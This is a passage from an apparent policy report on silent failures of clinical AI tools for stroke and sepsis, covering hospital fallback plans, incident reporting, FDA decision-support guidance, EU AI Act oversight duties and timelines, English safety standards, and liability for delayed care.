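A hospital could reduce the interruptions by reading scans immediately only when it knows the tool is down. That would save time on most nights but would not have helped the woman in the example, because nobody knew the queue was stuck. For stroke, where minutes matter and a blocked artery is common enough among the patients scanned, reading every scan immediately, even when the tool is working, seems worth the interruptions. For sepsis, keeping the ordinary rounds and adding checks when the software fails is more practical.

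Parallel reading may also help keep fallback readers in practice, because a radiologist who reads every suspected stroke scan before seeing the software's result keeps doing the task. But a backup neurologist may read such scans alone only a few times a year, and would need practice on old scans to be a dependable replacement.

Duplicate work comes mostly after the outage. At the hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network, staff had to send stored images to the archive by hand, and radiologists had to redictate their reports so they appeared in the record. This work can keep staff busy when the hospital needs them to recheck missed patients. The recheck should come first whenever a patient could still be treated in time.

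Small hospitals face the hardest choice. If nobody on site can read a CT angiogram at 2.30 in the morning, the fallback has to be either a radiologist elsewhere, reached over a connection that doesn't depend on the failed system, or an early transfer to a stroke centre. Joyce and colleagues advise that safeguards be practical and not unduly burdensome. A protocol that names a person who is never available would meet neither condition, and it could delay care by leading other staff to think someone was dealing with the patient.

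### Reporting delays and near misses

Without a deliberate effort to record the software's role, the incident report for the stroke case would probably read only "scan reported late." Patients rarely know that a tool was involved, as Joyce and colleagues point out, so they can't supply the missing information in a complaint.

Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety report form. When someone ticks it, a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the people accountable for that tool join the usual investigation. The reviewer records the event's cause, severity and any potential for harm, even if the patient was unharmed. Dashboards track how often events occur, by tool and location. Joyce and colleagues describe the system but give no figures on whether it finds more failures.

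The flag depends on the reporter suspecting the software, which is unlikely when the software's only part in the incident was failing to send an alert. A hospital could therefore check the tool's log after every late diagnosis of stroke or sepsis. ONC asks for a log of each use, recording the patient, the time, the software version, the input data and the output. If the log had no entry for the woman's scan, that would show that the software never processed it.

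A useful report would also record when the tool last worked, when its result was due, when someone noticed the problem and when a clinician acted. The hospital can use these times to work out the takeover time and which part of it took longest. The Health Sector Coordinating Council asks similar questions during an incident, including which patients and decisions the failure may have affected and how long it went undetected.

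Hospitals can also report AI problems to ECRI's Problem Reporting Network, which was extended to AI in August 2026. The network accepts reports of errors, malfunctions and near misses, and covers AI-enabled medical devices. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes an accompanying survey of 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, and 9% confirmed that an error had reached a patient or influenced a care decision. Another 35% were unsure.

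These percentages describe the leaders' experience, not how often AI makes mistakes. They also cover much more than emergency tools, and the leaders most often encountered software that writes notes from conversations with patients. The survey questions were about wrong outputs, so the answers could easily leave out alerts that never appeared.

Automatic data collection can catch some failures that nobody reports. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that gathers results from certain AI tools at participating hospitals and sends each hospital its own findings. According to Joyce and colleagues, the registry can detect a change in performance sooner than a single hospital could because it pools the data. To detect a stuck queue, such a registry would also need to count the scans that should have reached the software but didn't.

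## What regulators and accreditors require

A hospital has more reason to write and rehearse a fallback plan if a regulator or accreditor requires one. In the United States, the FDA supervises the companies that make medical devices, so its rules mostly concern the product. The European Union's AI Act also places duties on hospitals that use AI systems, but the most relevant duties don't apply yet.

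### Which decision-support software the FDA regulates

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains how the agency interprets this exemption. Software is exempt only if it passes all four of these tests.

| Test | To pass, the software must | Emergency tools that fail |
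|---|---|---|
| Input | Not analyse medical images, or signals from sensors and laboratory instruments | Stroke software that reads CT scans, programs that interpret electrocardiograms |
| Information | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline | The same tools, because they work on images or signals |
| Recommendation | Support a clinician's judgement without giving a specific diagnosis or directive | An alarm for sepsis |
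| Independent review | Let the clinician check the basis of a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it | Any tool for a critical, time-sensitive decision |

Stroke and electrocardiogram software would be devices regardless of urgency. Urgency matters more for software that works from the patient's record. One of the FDA's examples of a device is a program that uses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and then alerts a clinician. A program that warns about drug interactions can pass all four tests and so not count as a device.

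The FDA says tools for urgent decisions fail the independent-review test because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of a recommendation. The agency also argues that urgency increases automation bias because the user can't adequately consider other information. Its definition of automation bias includes failing to act because the tool gave no prompt.

The argument is plausible, although interruptions and harder cases didn't increase the bias in the prescribing experiment. More seriously, independent review only protects against recommendations the clinician can see. The neurologist in the invented stroke case received no alert and so had nothing to review.

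The FDA recommends that companies seeking the exemption design their software to alert the clinician to missing, corrupted or unexpected data, so that it passes the independent-review test. Tools for urgent decisions can't get the exemption, however well their output is explained, so the recommendation isn't aimed at them.

### What changed in 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed the recommendation test. The 2026 guidance instead considers urgency under the independent-review test, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the reference to automation bias also moved to that test.

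The first version, dated 6 January, was inconsistent. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, at least one passage still treated urgency as a reason to fail the recommendation test, which may have been an oversight. The FDA corrected the text on 29 January, deleting a reference to time-critical decisions. Several examples in the corrected text still attribute the failure to one test "or" the other. The law firm Covington concludes that the agency's overall approach to urgent tools is unchanged.

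The FDA also says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The software still has to meet the other criteria, so this policy doesn't cover tools for urgent decisions.

There is still no firm boundary around "time-critical". The FDA's examples offer some guidance:

- A program that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid enforcement. If it predicts a problem in the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device.
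- A program that uses measurements such as daily heart rate and blood pressure to predict a hospital stay for heart failure counts as time-critical, although its warning might come days ahead.
- A program that suggests several intravenous fluids for a hospital patient, based on daily blood tests, can be exempt.

A company whose software predicts deterioration over the next two days would have to guess which example its product most resembles. Covington points out that the FDA did not answer the questions its 2022 text had raised about this boundary.

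### Whether clearance requires a plan for the tool's absence

The guidance only defines which software is a device. A separate FDA regulation sets the conditions for clearing stroke software and other tools that prioritise medical images. The company must test the tool's performance, and the label must describe the intended patients, the training users need, and the situations in which the tool may fail or perform below expectations.

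The clearance regulation doesn't require a plan for when the software is down or specify who should read the scans then, so the fallback is up to the hospital. The SAFER Guides recommend a procedure for when AI is unavailable, but they are voluntary.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act calls a company that develops and sells an AI system a provider, and an organisation that uses one, such as a hospital, a deployer. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside safety assessment before sale. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, draft guidelines also discuss systems for triaging emergency patients, which can be high-risk under a separate list of uses.

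The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system in a safe state. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

The duty to make malfunctions detectable is the most useful of these when a tool fails silently. If the stroke software had displayed every scan that was due but had not arrived, someone could have noticed the stuck queue. It is unclear whether the law requires such a display, because the article requires only appropriate and proportionate measures.

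The passage on automation bias is weaker because it concerns over-reliance on the system's "output", and a hospital could argue that a missing alert isn't output. Awareness also may not change behaviour much, as the trial of doctors trained in AI suggested. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss how hard it would be to enforce a duty of awareness, and describe the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric.

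Hospitals have duties of their own under the European Commission's *Article 26*:

- **People:** assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- **Data:** make sure that any input data the hospital controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.
- **Monitoring:** follow the provider's instructions for monitoring the system, and suspend it if it may present a serious enough risk.
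- **Reporting:** tell the provider and the authorities about such a risk without undue delay, and about a serious incident immediately.
- **Logs:** keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where the hospital controls them.

The data duty might cover a laboratory change that stops lactate results from reaching a sepsis model. However, a hospital can meet its duty to suspend a faulty tool even if nobody knows who should take over. Neither article requires a fallback plan. Article 15 of the Act comes closest. It mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way for a provider to make a system robust, but it doesn't require them or make hospitals responsible for them.

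### When the European duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026.

| Rule | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Support for staff's understanding of AI | Already applies |
| High-risk uses on the Act's own list | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
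| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The Omnibus also softened the AI literacy duty, which already applies. Providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A hospital could presumably comply without testing whether a neurologist can work when the software is off.

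High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are covered only if they are intended for public authorities or their design later changes significantly. A stroke tool sold before August 2028 could therefore remain outside the rules for years. Hospitals that want the protections sooner would have to write them into contracts.

The European Commission could also limit the oversight duty in Article 14 for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 can be limited because device law already provides equal or better protection. The hospital duties in Article 26 are outside that range.

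One reason for the postponement was the lack of technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

The dates may not be final for medical devices. In September 2026, the TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a reform of device law could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members have a commercial interest in testing requirements. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will vote on the reform in December.

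### US accreditation guidance and the English standards

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Hospitals didn't have to follow it to be accredited. A fallback for when a tool fails isn't one of the seven elements, though a hospital could add one under governance or risk assessment.

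England has two mandatory standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. The 2018 versions require each manufacturer and organisation to appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer. Each must also keep a log of hazards, including those that arise from software faults, and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risks are acceptable.

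A hospital's log for stroke software might list "no alert because the scan never arrived", with a late thrombectomy as the possible harm. The hospital then has to decide how to reduce that risk, perhaps by having a radiologist open every suspected stroke scan immediately. This process can lead to a fallback suited to the ward, but only if somebody thinks of the fault in advance. Even then, the hospital could decide that an on-screen warning is enough.

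| Rules or guidance | Fallback | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA regulation on image-triage tools | Not required | The label must describe it | The company tests performance |
| EU AI Act, once it applies | No hospital plan required | Required for staff who oversee the system | The provider tests the system, and the hospital monitors it |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Not one of the seven elements | Recommended for each role | Local checks and monitoring recommended |
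| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Needed if the hazard analysis calls for it | One possible way to reduce a risk | Organisations check that their safety measures work |

The testing in the last column mostly concerns the software or its safeguards. None of the four specifically requires staff to rehearse a shift without the tool.

### Who is liable for the delay

If the woman in the invented stroke case were left disabled, she might sue the neurologist, the hospital or the software company. There is no well-known court decision about a clinician who waited for a tool that was down, so lawyers have to argue from general principles. In a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha examined 51 American cases about injuries involving software. Most concerned conventional software, and the cases offer limited guidance on AI.

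One view is that the neurologist remains responsible because the software only assists. A court would ask what a reasonably careful neurologist would have done with a patient who suddenly couldn't speak. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in *JAMA* in 2019 that American doctors are safest when they follow the usual standard of care, whatever the AI recommends. On this view, a neurologist who would normally have opened the scan at 2.30 can't excuse the delay by saying that no alert reached their phone.

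If most stroke specialists come to wait for the alert, however, the neurologist could argue that waiting was reasonable. This defence has some support in English law, because a doctor isn't negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, provided the practice stands up to logical scrutiny. The defence would be weak if the hospital had announced that the tool was down, or if the company had warned that the software often misses blockages in smaller branches.

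A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it may also be at fault for failing to monitor a decision tool or name someone to take over from it. The case against the hospital is strongest when the tool failed silently. Mello and Guha suggest that hospitals judge a tool's legal risk partly by how likely someone is to catch an error before it harms a patient. That is unlikely when a tool used for urgent decisions fails silently.

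The software company would probably reply that its product was never meant to replace the radiologist's reading, and the FDA's 2022 letter on stroke software supports that argument. It is also often unclear in American law whether software counts as a product for which a manufacturer is strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness). A new EU directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient would still generally have to show that the software was defective and caused the injury, which might be difficult if the fault lay in the hospital's own network.

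Proving that the delay caused the disability may be the hardest part of these claims. Suppose the woman had a 45% chance of a good outcome, and half an hour's delay reduced it by 11%, the figure from the stroke review, to about 40%. Of 100 patients like her, about 60 would do badly after the delay, but 55 of them would have done badly anyway. She therefore couldn't show that the delay more likely than not caused her disability, even if everyone agreed that someone had been careless.

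The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected a claim of this kind in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a case that did not involve software. A doctor's mistake had delayed a patient's cancer treatment and reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The claim failed because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Some American states do allow patients to claim for the lost chance itself.
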